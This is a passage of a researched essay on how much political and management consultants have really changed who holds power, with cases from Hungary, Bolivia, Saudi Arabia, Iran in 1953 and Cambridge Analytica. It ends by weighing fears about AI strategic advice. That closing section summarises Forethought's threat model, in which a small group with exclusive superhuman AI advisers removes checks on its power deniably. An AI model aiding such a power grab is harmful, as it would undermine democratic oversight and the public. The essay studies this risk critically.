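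Some of the evidence for Magyar's approach comes from the earlier European Parliament election of June 2024. *Challenging the ruler by visiting the voter*, by Rácz, Bódi and Kovalcsik, studies the roughly 200 rallies he held in 185 towns and villages before that vote. Tisza had no canvassers or phone banks at the time, which made the effect of the rallies unusually easy to separate from that of other campaigning. The paper compares places near a rally with similar places further away, and assumes that the effect fades to nothing at 45 kilometres. It estimates that a rally added 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points to Tisza's share in the place Magyar visited, and that the rallies account for about a tenth of the party's national vote.

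Magyar didn't choose the places he visited at random, so matching may not have removed every difference between them and the places he didn't visit. But the estimate is far larger than the effect of campaign contact in American general elections. A plausible reason is that the government's allies controlled the news, so a visit could tell people about a candidate they hardly knew. Rácz and colleagues found some support for this in Google searches. Fidesz's hold on the media may therefore have made Magyar's visits more effective.

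Fidesz's own polling was very inaccurate. In early March, its favoured research institute, Századvég, estimated that the party would win between 54 and 66 of the 106 districts. A few days before the election, a second Századvég survey put Fidesz two points ahead, although independent pollsters had Tisza well ahead. The party's leaders believed Századvég. Fidesz lost the list vote by nearly 15 points and won ten districts. The institute depended on the government, and people may also have hesitated to tell an interviewer at their door that they opposed it. Orbán had spent sixteen years making it risky to contradict him, so he may have been unable to get honest polling however much he paid.

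Some Fidesz politicians blame the defeat on Balázs Orbán, whom they describe as indecisive. But losing parties often blame the strategist, and he had taken over a campaign that his experienced predecessor thought the old methods couldn't win. After years of economic stagnation and corruption scandals, a better campaign might have denied Tisza its two-thirds majority but probably couldn't have saved the government.

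### Winning and losing Bolivia

Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, a wealthy mine owner, was an elected politician, not a strongman, but his case shows how little a campaign victory can achieve. He had been president of Bolivia from 1993 to 1997, and many voters disliked him. When he ran again in 2002, he hired Greenberg Carville Shrum, a firm whose partners had worked for Bill Clinton and Al Gore. Rachel Boynton filmed the consultants at work for her documentary *Our Brand Is Crisis* (2005).

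The consultants used polls and focus groups to find a message that could work for an unpopular candidate. They decided to tell voters that Bolivia was in crisis and needed someone with experience. They also encouraged attacks on the front-runner, Manfred Reyes Villa, a former mayor and army officer.

In June Sánchez de Lozada came first with 22.5% of the vote. Evo Morales, the leader of the coca growers, and Reyes Villa each won 20.9%, with Morales ahead by only a few hundred votes. The consultants may well have made the difference, since swaying one or two voters in a hundred would have been enough. Because nobody had a majority, Bolivian law required Congress to choose between the top two candidates, and many of its members would not accept Morales. Reyes Villa might have been harder to beat if he had finished second. The US ambassador also influenced the result, probably in Morales's favor,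 by warning Bolivians days before the vote not to elect him.

Congress chose Sánchez de Lozada as president in August 2002, although more than three-quarters of voters had voted for other candidates. The following February he proposed an income tax, police officers mutinied, and dozens of people died in fighting between police, soldiers and protesters. Later that year, protesters blocked roads over a plan to export natural gas through Chile, which many Bolivians still resented for taking their coastline in the nineteenth century. Soldiers killed dozens more people, the vice president withdrew his support, and Sánchez de Lozada resigned in October 2003 and flew to the United States.

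His consultants had found a way to win with less than a quarter of the vote. That was enough under Bolivia's rules, but it left him without the support he needed for unpopular decisions. A less divisive campaign might have given him more allies, though he could easily have lost with it. Morales won the next presidential election, in 2005, with 54%.

### Do foreign consultants usually win?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often foreign consultants' clients win. Compiling one would be difficult because some of the work is secret. Finkelstein and Birnbaum at first hid their work for Orbán, who rarely mentioned Finkelstein in public even later. American law requires people who lobby in Washington for foreign governments to register, but not consultants who only advise campaigns abroad. Researchers would therefore have to rely heavily on press reports and consultants'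 own client lists, which presumably favour the winners.

Finkelstein's reputation abroad began with Israel's 1996 election. Netanyahu had been about 20 points behind the prime minister, Shimon Peres, and Finkelstein's advertisements claimed that Peres would divide Jerusalem. Netanyahu won by 50.5% to 49.5%. The race was so close that the advertisements could have decided it, but so could many other things, above all the suicide bombings that killed about sixty people that February and March and wiped out much of Peres's lead.

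Netanyahu kept Finkelstein for the next election, in 1999. His opponent, Ehud Barak, hired Stanley Greenberg, James Carville and Robert Shrum, the partners who later went to Bolivia, and won by 12 points. Finkelstein's work alone therefore can't explain why Netanyahu won the first election and lost the second.

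## Management consultancies in authoritarian governments

Management consultancies such as McKinsey & Company and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) mostly sell governments advice on running a state, including how to reform schools or attract investment, whereas campaign consultants sell advice on winning votes. Many authoritarian rulers hire these consultancies. Democracy Digest's *Weaponizing advice?* reports that the consulting market in the Gulf monarchies passed $2.8 billion in 2017, almost half of it in Saudi Arabia.

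Advice on running a state can also help a ruler hold power. Better tax collection pays for soldiers, better hospitals remove a reason to protest, and a reorganisation can take a budget away from a rival prince. But good administrative advice can be politically dangerous. Cutting fuel subsidies, for example, may save a lot of money but set off protests.

A ruler might hire consultants for several reasons:

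- They may know things that his own officials don't.
- A famous firm's name may make his plans look more legitimate.
- They can provide cover for decisions he has already made, as Kuklick thought strategists did for American politicians.
- He or one of his ministers can use them as a weapon against rival officials.

### Advisers in the Gulf palaces

Calvert Jones's *Adviser to the King* (2019) draws on nineteen months of fieldwork in the Gulf monarchies between 2009 and 2017. Jones, a political scientist, conducted more than 65 interviews with expert advisers, most of them foreigners, and watched advisers with rulers at palace events. Most of her evidence concerns school reform.

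Jones divided decisions into three phases: diagnosing the problem, comparing solutions, and choosing one. Experts helped most in the first. They collected data that the rulers said nobody had compiled before, and they heard things from teachers and parents that rarely reached the palace. Some early reports were blunt. An adviser in Bahrain said a McKinsey report on the country's schools revealed "very embarrassing" things, though the public soon forgot it.

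Experts who stayed longer became less candid. A ruler could dismiss them without explanation, other firms were always ready to replace them, and foreigners could also lose their visas. Experts also expected to be blamed for failures. A RAND adviser in Qatar said that his team only presented options and the emir chose among them, but that people called it the "RAND reform" when things went wrong. Jones found more omission and vagueness than outright lying, although one former consultant admitted inventing some performance indicators. Many advisers stated an objection once and then dropped it.

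In one of her examples, an adviser in the United Arab Emirates planned to reform all the schools in seven years. The education minister cut this to five, and Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, then cut it to three. The adviser accepted this despite his doubts. When another expert warned an audience of ruling officials that no other country had reformed its schools without a lot of time and commitment, they replied, "Excellent! Then we will be the first."

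Jones concludes that experts unintentionally encourage rulers to believe in shortcuts. When a reform disappoints, the rulers blame the team that worked on it and hire another. In Bahrain, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) replaced McKinsey on school reform and, according to a local adviser, made some of the same recommendations.

Much of this evidence comes from the advisers themselves, who have reason to say they gave good advice that rulers ignored. But several also admitted to going along with plans they thought unrealistic, which makes their accounts more believable. A bigger limitation is that Jones couldn't compare these reforms with similar ones that had no experts, and rulers might have been just as overconfident if they had heard only from their courtiers.

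### Do experts make reforms more popular?

One of the UAE's ruling monarchs told Jones that hiring top experts shows citizens that their rulers take problems seriously. In three experiments with Kuwaiti university students, she tested whether hiring experts wins support. The students read invented news articles about a planned reform, and the table shows their average support on a scale from 0 to 100.

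| Students | What the articles described | Support for the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 281 women | No experts | 67 |
| | International experts | 63 |
| 200 women | American experts | 63 |
| | Kuwaiti experts | 71 |
| | Chinese experts | 71 |
| 167 men | Experts who arrived yesterday | 49 |
| | Experts who had worked in Kuwait for ten years | 71 |

In the first experiment, support fell slightly when experts were involved. The gap grew to eight points after students read that a similar project in the UAE had failed. Students who read about experts also expressed slightly less patriotism, but they were more optimistic about progress in general. They guessed that Kuwait, which had never won a Nobel Prize, would win about ten in the next decade, while the other students guessed six.

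The second experiment suggests that students didn't object to foreigners as such, since Chinese experts did as well as Kuwaiti ones. Jones thinks Kuwaitis were frustrated with Western teams because they had watched so many come and go. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

The third experiment had the largest effect, but some of it may come from the wording, since saying that the experts "arrived yesterday" makes the government sound careless. The experiment also had no comparison group without experts, so it doesn't show that long-serving experts increase support. If its result holds more widely, rulers face an awkward choice, because experts seem to be most candid when they are new, which is also when the public trusts them least.

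The experiments are modest evidence that using experts doesn't make a ruler more legitimate at home, because these students were judging imaginary reforms and loving Kuwait is different from being loyal to its ruler. The experiments also don't test whether a famous firm impresses foreign investors and governments, and Jones thinks rulers may gain something with those audiences.

### Vision 2030 and the crown prince's rivals

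King Salman took the Saudi throne in January 2015 and put his son Mohammed bin Salman in charge of the defence ministry and a new economic council. In April 2016 the prince announced Vision 2030, a plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's McKinsey reshuffle* said a McKinsey report from December 2015 seemed to have inspired the plan. Jones heard that some people called the planning ministry the "Ministry of McKinsey".

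Saudi Arabia would probably have produced a plan to diversify its economy without McKinsey, though the firm may have influenced the targets and the pace. Saudi governments had been promising diversification since their first five-year plan in 1970, and the oil price had fallen by more than half since mid-2014.

Jones found officials using consultants against one another. An adviser in Bahrain described how the prime minister, the crown prince and the education minister used rival teams of experts to compete over school reform. Rulers in the UAE created expert-led education councils that largely bypassed the ministry. Vision 2030 presumably helped Mohammed bin Salman similarly by giving him a reason to bring more of the government under his control.

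King Salman's decrees and the security forces mattered much more than consultancies in the rise of his son, Mohammed bin Salman, to power in Saudi Arabia. The king removed the previous crown prince in June 2017 and gave Mohammed the title. That November the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen, many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh.

### Three names in a report

After the Saudi government announced austerity measures in 2015, McKinsey measured the public's reaction. According to BusinessLIVE's *McKinsey 'horrified' its report on Saudi Arabia's policies used* (2018), McKinsey's nine-page document found that the policies got twice as much coverage on Twitter as in the traditional news media, and that negative comments outnumbered positive ones.

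A McKinsey report on the Saudi public's reaction to austerity measures identified three people who were driving the conversation on Twitter, the writer Khalid al-Alkami, the dissident Omar Abdulaziz, who lived in Canada, and an anonymous user called Ahmad. The New York Times revealed this in October 2018, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts as *Saudis' Image Makers*. Alkami was later arrested, according to a human rights group, and Abdulaziz said that the authorities imprisoned two of his brothers. Business Insider adds that Abdulaziz was hacked and the anonymous account was shut down.

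McKinsey replied that no Saudi authority had commissioned the document, that it used public information and that it was intended mainly for an internal audience. The firm said it was "horrified by the possibility, however remote" of misuse but had seen no evidence of any.

The arrests came after the report, but that doesn't prove the report caused them. Prominent critics are easy to find, and the government had its own people watching Twitter. A company measuring reactions to a new product would do much the same analysis, and identifying the most influential complainers would be harmless. But when a government jails its critics, such a list can help the ruler hold power, whatever its author intended.

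### What the consultants couldn't disclose

In 2023 a US Senate subcommittee began an inquiry into investment in American golf by the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund chaired by the crown prince. It asked McKinsey, BCG and two smaller firms for records of their work for the fund. The firms refused, and Senators Blumenthal and Johnson (2024) noted that all four still hadn't complied with subpoenas issued in November 2023. The fund had sued the firms in Saudi Arabia to stop them from responding, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations will Continue its Inquiry*.

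At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in February 2024, the heads of McKinsey and BCG said that their employees in Saudi Arabia could go to jail if the firms handed over details of their work there without the kingdom's approval (The Irish Times, *McKinsey and BCG warn staff face jail if they reveal Saudi work*, 2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, warned that companies might use foreign contracts to escape American law (*Chair Blumenthal Opening Statement*, 2024). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund replied that it had helped its advisers produce thousands of pages (*PIF Statement on the U.S. Senate Permanent Committee on Investigations Hearing*, 2024).

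If staff could be jailed for disclosing their work, they were presumably also wary of contradicting the client. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the firms' claims of success or their critics' accusations.

### Neom's profit forecasts

Mohammed bin Salman launched Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast, in 2017. Its centrepiece was to be the Line, a pair of parallel skyscrapers 106 miles long and 1,640 feet high. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal described an internal audit of the project. The blog Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted the article as *What Went Wrong at Saudi Arabia's Futuristic Metropolis in the Desert*.

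The audit, a "final draft" of more than 100 pages, found that executives, at times with McKinsey's help, had put unrealistically optimistic assumptions into the business plan to justify rising costs. It reported "evidence of deliberate manipulation" by some managers. A separate draft presentation to the board put the cost of finishing Neom by 2080 at $8.8 trillion, more than 25 times the annual Saudi budget. Neom said the newspaper had misinterpreted the figures.

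The method depended on the internal rate of return, which is roughly the yearly profit on an investment as a percentage of its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resort costs $10 billion and should earn $900 million a year indefinitely, a return of 9%. If the cost rises to $13 billion, the return falls to about 7%. The planners can get back to 9% by making the resort cheaper or by assuming that it will earn $1.17 billion a year. The second option only requires changing a spreadsheet, and nobody can check the assumption until the resort opens.

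The costs of Trojena, Neom's planned ski resort, rose by more than $10 billion, and its expected return fell to 7%, below the target of about 9%. Planners then raised the assumed price of a night's luxury camping from $216 to $704, and of a room in a hiking hotel from $489 to $1,866. These and other changes raised the expected return to 9.3%.

The auditors also said that McKinsey validated the financial projections for Sindalah, an island resort, after another adviser refused. Because McKinsey had also worked on the planning, they recommended looking into possible conflicts of interest. People familiar with McKinsey's fees said they had exceeded $130 million in a single year. A firm earning such fees has a reason to keep the project going, like a campaign consultant who earns a percentage of the advertising budget. McKinsey said that any claim it was involved in manipulating financial reports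 was false, that it had strict protocols to prevent conflicts, and that it was not responsible for Sindalah's integrated financial reporting.

If the audit is right, consultants provided cover, but mainly for executives who were afraid to give the crown prince bad news. Before a key meeting, one executive told colleagues and McKinsey consultants that "we must not proactively mention cost at all". The crown prince was partly responsible too, since he rejected a proposal to save money by reducing the Line's height. Jones found the same pattern in education, where much less money was at stake. Together, her interviews and the audit make the evidence that consultants provide cover about as strong as the evidence that they provide knowledge, and much stronger than the evidence that they provide legitimacy at home.

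### The backlash of 2026

By January 2026 Neom had laid off several hundred of its roughly 6,000 staff and set up a new unit to improve oversight, according to Semafor's *Saudi's NEOM creates new unit to boost oversight*. Khaleej Times' *Some Neom projects have been delayed, not cancelled, says Saudi PIF chief* (2026) reports that in April the PIF's governor called finishing the Line by 2030 "not a must have". He said Neom hadn't cancelled any projects, but Zawya's *PIF has not cancelled any project in NEOM, says Al-Rumayyan* notes that it had ended construction contracts that year for work that could be worth more than $5 billion.

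In May the Saudi government ordered ministries and state-controlled entities to stop paying consultants until the end of June, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia freezes consultancy payments*. The finance ministry denied delaying payments and said it had paid 99.5% of invoices on time. Semafor describes a wider backlash against large fees and growing project budgets. In 2025 the country's sovereign wealth fund had already barred PwC from new contracts for a year.

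If Jones is right, we should expect rulers to blame the consultants. But Saudi Arabia also had good financial reasons to cut spending, including low oil prices and the war between the United States and Iran. In November the economy minister said the country had moved from spending "at any cost" to spending "at the right cost", according to Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia shifts Vision 2030 spending amid economic and security pressure* (2026).

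The consultants are still in Saudi Arabia. BCG announced a larger Riyadh office in September, and Libnanews' *Advice in Saudi Arabia* reports that the firm has more than 350 consultants there and has carried out over 2,000 projects in the country since 2008.

### Better services and stronger rulers

Consultancies can defend this work by saying that they improve services and leave politics to the client. BCG says it aims to improve productivity, costs and the quality of services. McKinsey said in 2018 that it would never do work that "seeks to target individuals based on their views". People in autocracies need good schools and hospitals as much as anyone else, so refusing to help could punish them for a government they didn't choose.

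Parts of Vision 2030 have also gone well. The Wall Street Journal reports that millions of women have joined the labour force. The consultants' contribution is hard to judge because the most important changes, such as letting women drive, needed a decision from the ruler more than expertise. Libnanews points out that BCG's account of its own work is not an independent measure of what clients gained.

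Even if the work did improve services, it would also strengthen the ruler, since he has less to fear from subjects who are better off. But the effect on Mohammed bin Salman's position was probably small. He kept control of the state after Neom had spent more than $50 billion and fallen years behind schedule. A ruler with oil revenue, obedient security forces and no elections can stay in power despite a lot of bad advice.

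## How advisers come to be credited with victories

Most of what we know about advisers comes from the advisers themselves, their clients and their enemies, all of whom have reasons to misreport how much the advice mattered. They usually exaggerate its importance, but rulers also hide good advice or take the credit for it, so we can't correct the record just by assuming that every adviser did less than people say.

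### Who tells the story

A consultant uses his past wins to get new contracts, so his memoirs and interviews are partly advertisements. He can mislead people without saying anything false. If he has won 20 races and lost 20, he can list all the wins but only five of the losses on his website, which gives him an 80% success rate.

Several advisers can also claim the same victory. Gleb Pavlovsky has described his team's work on Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996. That July, Time magazine ran a cover story, billed as "Yanks to the Rescue", about a group of American consultants who had secretly advised the campaign from a Moscow hotel. A film about them, *Spinning Boris*, followed in 2003. Both teams may have helped, but neither had much reason to emphasize the other's work, or the support Yeltsin received from businessmen and television channels.

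Journalists and historians like to credit a victory to someone's clever plan, which makes a better story than an economic recovery or a divided opposition. This taste is very old, and probably helped create the legends of Su Qin and Zhang Yi in China and of the minister who supposedly wrote the *Arthashastra*.

### Experiments on credit and blame

People with nothing to sell also make this mistake. Attribution bias is the tendency to credit or blame a person for results that circumstances produced. Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, studied it with a game in which a group does only as well as its least hardworking member. Weber (2015), in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*, illustrates such a game with payoffs that fit this formula, where effort runs from 0 to 100:

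payoff = 100 + 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (your own effort)

If everyone gives 100, everyone gets 200. If you give 100 and somebody else gives nothing, you get 0, and you would have done better to give nothing too. So working hard makes sense only if you trust everyone else to do the same, which is harder in a large group. If each person has a 95% chance of making a full effort, both members of a pair will do so about 90% of the time, but all the members of a group of ten only about 60% of the time.

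The researchers had small and large groups play the game for eight rounds. After the second round, a randomly chosen leader gave each group a short speech urging high effort. Immediately afterwards, players in small and large groups rated their leaders about the same. By the end, the small groups had mostly succeeded and the large ones had mostly failed. Players now rated the small groups' leaders almost 1.5 points higher than the large groups' leaders on a nine-point scale, and players in large groups were more willing to pay to replace their leader.

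Leaders may still be useful. Effort rose in both kinds of group after the speeches, and Weber describes other experiments in which a leader's words worked about as well as extra pay, or better. But the players wrongly credited leaders with a difference that came from group size. Voters seem to make a similar mistake. Weber cites a study by the economist Justin Wolfers, which found that American governors gain and lose votes because of oil price changes they don't control. A governor's campaign consultant presumably shares the undeserved credit and blame.

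In 1985 James Meindl and colleagues used the phrase "the romance of leadership" to describe people's excessive faith in leaders as an explanation for results. *Leading questions* summarises three of their experiments, in which people were more likely to attribute an organisation's results to its leader when the results were extremely good or extremely bad. If the same is true of advisers, landslides should produce the most famous ones. But a candidate who wins by 20 points would probably have won with any competent adviser, so the adviser often matters least in landslides.

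A 1987 study found that people think better of an organisation when they hear that its leaders caused its results, but when Hammond, Schyns and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *The Romance of Leadership*, the new studies did not support that finding. The 1985 claim is separate, so people may still overestimate what leaders do, even if this does not make them think better of the organisation.

People also judge the quality of a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that killed 8% of patients but would otherwise relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew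 the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Twenty students is a tiny sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found a larger effect. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. A successful outcome raised ratings of the decision by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count were influenced by it.

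Baron and Hershey point out that a result can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the decision maker knew things that the person judging it doesn't. People judging a political adviser are usually in this position. A win is weak evidence that the adviser's plan was good, but these experiments suggest that most people will treat it as much stronger evidence.

### Kermit Roosevelt in Tehran

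In his memoir *Countercoup* (1979), the CIA officer Kermit Roosevelt described directing the operation that overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in August 1953. By his account, the shah told him afterwards that he owed his throne to God, his people, his army and Roosevelt. President Eisenhower, who heard Roosevelt report on the operation that autumn, wrote in his diary that the report seemed more like a dime novel than historical fact.

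The CIA planned for the shah to dismiss Mosaddegh by decree and for army officers to enforce it. The plan failed on the night of 15 August, when soldiers loyal to Mosaddegh arrested the colonel who delivered the decree. The shah fled the country. American government documents from the next few days, many published by the State Department in 2017, show that officials in Washington thought the operation was over. On 18 August the under secretary of state told Eisenhower that the United States would probably have to "snuggle up to" Mosaddegh. CIA headquarters told Roosevelt to stop unless he had strong reasons to continue. On 19 August crowds and army units took control of Tehran and Mosaddegh fell. According to a secret history that one of the planners wrote for the CIA in 1954, officials at headquarters first took the news for a bad joke.

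The plan Washington had approved failed, and historians disagree about who deserves credit for what happened on 19 August. Roosevelt had stayed in Tehran, hidden the general who was to replace Mosaddegh, and helped to publicise the shah's decree. The political scientist Mark Gasiorowski, who interviewed participants, considers the CIA's role crucial. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues in *Iran and the CIA* (2010) that senior clerics and their followers did more to bring the crowds out.

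Roosevelt's decision to stay probably mattered, since the decree gave officers a legal reason to change sides and many of them might not have heard of it otherwise. But he also had money and a network of Iranian agents, and Mosaddegh had already lost many of his clerical and military supporters. The memoir is most believable where it makes Roosevelt's own part look smaller, in the warning he says he gave in Washington that such operations work only if the country's people and army want the same thing as the plotters.

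### Cambridge Analytica and Team Jorge

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became notorious in 2018 for using personal data that the academic Aleksandr Kogan had collected from Facebook users and their friends. The company and its parent, SCL, claimed to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults. Many people concluded that it had found a way to control voters.

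Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, searched the company's offices and tried to reconstruct what it had done with the data. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) said that the 5,000 figure appeared to be an exaggeration. The letter lists some of the data sets the company held in 2015 and, for some of these, gives the number of data points per person. Someone who appeared in all the data sets with a stated number would have had about 4,100 data points (50 from voter files, 3,500 from consumer data, 570 Facebook likes and 10 personality measures). The largest of these data sets covered 160 million people, and the Facebook data covered only 30 million. The list is incomplete, but the company would have needed a lot more data for its claim to be true.

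The methods were also ordinary. Staff mostly used free, widely available software to predict traits such as a voter's party or personality. The ICO thought these predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data the company hadn't used to build its models. Some employees privately worried that their bosses' public claims didn't match the work.

The ICO found no evidence that Cambridge Analytica had worked on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Byline Times (2020) objected that informed critics had never made that allegation, and that pro-Brexit figures were using a letter of limited scope to suggest that nobody had done anything wrong. The objection is fair about the letter's scope, since the ICO was investigating the use of personal data and didn't measure whether any advertisement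 changed votes. It also couldn't establish which data the company had used in which campaign. But some journalists kept making the allegation. Andrzejewski (2023), in *Team Jorge*, still wrote that Cambridge Analytica had contributed to the Brexit vote.

Cambridge Analytica had told clients that it could change elections. Horrified critics repeated this claim as an accusation, which helped to advertise the company. Cobbe (2020), in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, thinks that the firm ended up distracting people from Facebook, which had far more data and reach.

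Cambridge Analytica's clients did not always win. The firm worked for Ted Cruz in the 2016 Republican primaries before working for Donald Trump, who beat him. A billionaire reportedly paid it about £2 million to help President Goodluck Jonathan in Nigeria's 2015 election, according to Quartz's *Cambridge Analytica tried to sway Nigeria's last elections with Buhari's hacked emails*, but Jonathan lost to Muhammadu Buhari.

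An Israeli group called Team Jorge also worked to re-elect Jonathan, according to ICIR, a Nigerian news organisation citing the Guardian. In 2022 its leader, Tal Hanan, pitched the group's services to three undercover reporters. He claimed that it had worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. He didn't name the clients or explain what counted as success, so nobody can check his figures.

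Reporters confirmed some of what the group could do. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how Hanan opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, who worked for the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto, and sent a message from it. The reporters contacted the recipient, who still had the message. They also traced more than 1,700 fake Twitter accounts to 21 of the group's campaigns. But breaking into an account doesn't show that the group could win an election. Ruto became president a few weeks after the hack. OCCRP thinks the group was probably helping his opponent but couldn't find out who had hired it, and Andrzejewski says there is no definitive proof that it tried to manipulate the election.

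Neither election contradicts Hanan's total. Nigeria's could be one of the six failures he admitted to. Computing's *How Cambridge Analytica-linked 'Team Jorge' manipulated global elections* reports that he mentioned an ongoing African campaign, apparently the Kenyan one, separately from the 33. Events in Chad give a better reason to doubt the total. The reporters pretended to represent a client who wanted Chad's October 2022 election postponed, and Hanan's group asked for at least 6 million euros. The reporters never hired him, but the authorities postponed the election for two years anyway. If a real client had paid, Hanan could have counted the postponement as another success.

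### The wizard in fiction

Sometimes outsiders do most of the exaggerating of an adviser's influence. Vladislav Surkov, who managed Russia's political parties for Vladimir Putin, was already a minor celebrity in the West when Giuliano da Empoli published *The Wizard of the Kremlin* in French in 2022. In the novel, Vadim Baranov, a retired adviser modelled on Surkov, spends a night telling the narrator how he helped to create Putin's system. The book appeared a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and many French readers treated it as a guide to Putin's thinking. Olivier Assayas turned it into a film in 2025.

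Giuliano da Empoli, who had advised an Italian prime minister, presented *The Wizard of the Kremlin* as fiction, and a novel needs a character who understands what is going on. But the story gives one man, Vadim Baranov, who is modelled on Vladislav Surkov, a part in events that involved many strategists, officials and television executives. Pavlovsky's team, for example, had planned the search for Yeltsin's successor. Surkov didn't discourage the legend. Most people think he wrote a 2009 novel about a cynical publicist that appeared under another name.

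In his own book about the Kremlin, which Aspen Institute Central Europe reviewed, Pavlovsky attacks Surkov, whom he calls the "power designer", but he also complains that Russia's rulers consider themselves "infinitely wiser than their counselors" and have nobody they take seriously enough to argue with. Pavlovsky had recently lost his contract, so he may have been bitter. If he was right, though, even a brilliant adviser would have had much less influence than Baranov.

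### When advisers get too little credit

Rulers have good reasons to play down the advice they take. A leader looks less impressive if he admits that somebody else thought of his best policy, and Han Fei told rulers to keep the credit for successes and let their ministers take the blame for failures.

Blaming the adviser also suits the ruler's subjects, because attacking a bad counsellor is safer than attacking a king. In 1536, rebels in the north of England professed loyalty to Henry VIII while demanding that he punish his chief minister, Thomas Cromwell. Henry had Cromwell executed four years later, after other failures. Within a year, according to the French ambassador, Henry was complaining that his councillors had tricked him into killing the most faithful servant he had ever had.

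Secret advice may leave no records. The CIA has said that in the early 1960s it destroyed many of its records of the 1953 operation. Several senior figures at Cambridge Analytica refused to talk to the ICO, and some of the computers the ICO seized were damaged or encrypted. Hanan told the reporters that his group's power came partly from its opponents not knowing it existed. The most successful secret adviser in history could be unknown, but that isn't a reason to believe any particular claim of secret success.

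Advice against doing something is especially easy to overlook. An adviser who talks a president out of a hopeless war has no victory to point to, and the war's supporters can keep saying it would have been easy to win.

### Evidence that avoids both problems

Documents written before the outcome are useful because the writers didn't yet know what they would need to explain. The messages of 18 August 1953 show that the CIA was not in control throughout, though we might think it had been if Roosevelt's memoir were our only source. A dated memo can also prove that an adviser suggested a policy before the ruler who took credit for it, but not that the policy worked or that nobody else would have suggested it.

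To find out whether a person made a difference, we need a comparison in which he is absent for reasons unrelated to how things were going. Weber describes a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. Economic growth often changed afterwards, especially in autocracies, which suggests that those leaders had mattered. Researchers could study advisers the same way by collecting cases in which one died suddenly while his client stayed in power. They would first have to identify the advisers who worked in secret, and an adviser who had already trained his client's staff might seem not to have mattered even if he had.

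Experiments are better still, but they require many similar decisions and a client willing to have some of them made at random. A campaign consultant could write down how much difference he expects his plan to make, then follow it in a randomly chosen half of a state's districts and use the second-best plan in the rest. An established consultant has little reason to agree to this, since clients already believe he is worth the money.

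## Does the record support fears about AI strategic advice?

Fears about AI strategic advice usually rest on the belief that a few brilliant human advisers won power for clients who would otherwise have failed. The argument has five premises.

1. Strategic counsel has sometimes changed who held power.
2. The quality of the adviser's thinking made the difference, more than the office, troops or money that came with it.
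3. Thinking of that quality was scarce.
4. AI can supply it in quantity, loyally and in secret.
5. The client's opponents won't have an equal supply.

If all five claims are true, a small group with the right AI could take or keep power that human advisers couldn't have won for it. If any of them is false, AI might still help such a group, but probably in some way other than by giving advice.

### Forethought against "normal technology"

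Forethought makes the strongest case for worry. It thinks AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategic planning, persuasion and other skills useful for seizing power could plausibly exist within five or ten years. If each copy needed only as much computing power as a human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. They would work around the clock, and each might do a month's thinking in a day. A leader with exclusive access would have "unprecedented cognitive resources for political strategy" and could use them to win large majorities, form alliances, find legal loopholes and remove checks on his power while keeping each step deniable.

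Forethought worries at least as much about AI that replaces soldiers and officials as about AI advice, since even dictators have always needed people who might refuse an order. It concedes that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, so its fear of AI advice depends on the group having exclusive access. It expects access to narrow because frontier AI is getting more expensive to develop, companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and executives or heads of state could demand unrestricted versions for themselves.

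The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the strongest contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. Computers easily beat people at chess because speed matters so much, but few real tasks are like that. Many depend so heavily on chance that skilled people already do nearly as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI could make strategic advice cheaper without making it much better.

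According to a later guide on the website AI as Normal Technology, many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. This fits the history of advisers fairly well, because being cleverer would not have given Machiavelli an army.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Forethought more than it seems. They count concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the most important risks if AI is a normal technology, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will out-think people.

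### The premises about human advisers

Strategic advice has sometimes changed who held power, and the most plausible examples are close elections. Consultants may well have decided Bolivia's 2002 election, in which less than two percentage points separated the top three candidates, and Arthur Finkelstein's advertisements could have decided Israel's in 1996. Kermit Roosevelt's decision to stay in Tehran probably mattered to the 1953 coup, although he brought money and agents as well as ideas. There is no good evidence that a manual ever brought anyone to power. Good advice to coup plotters would mostly show up in the record as extra attempts, so it could have changed a number of governments without raising the success rate of coups.

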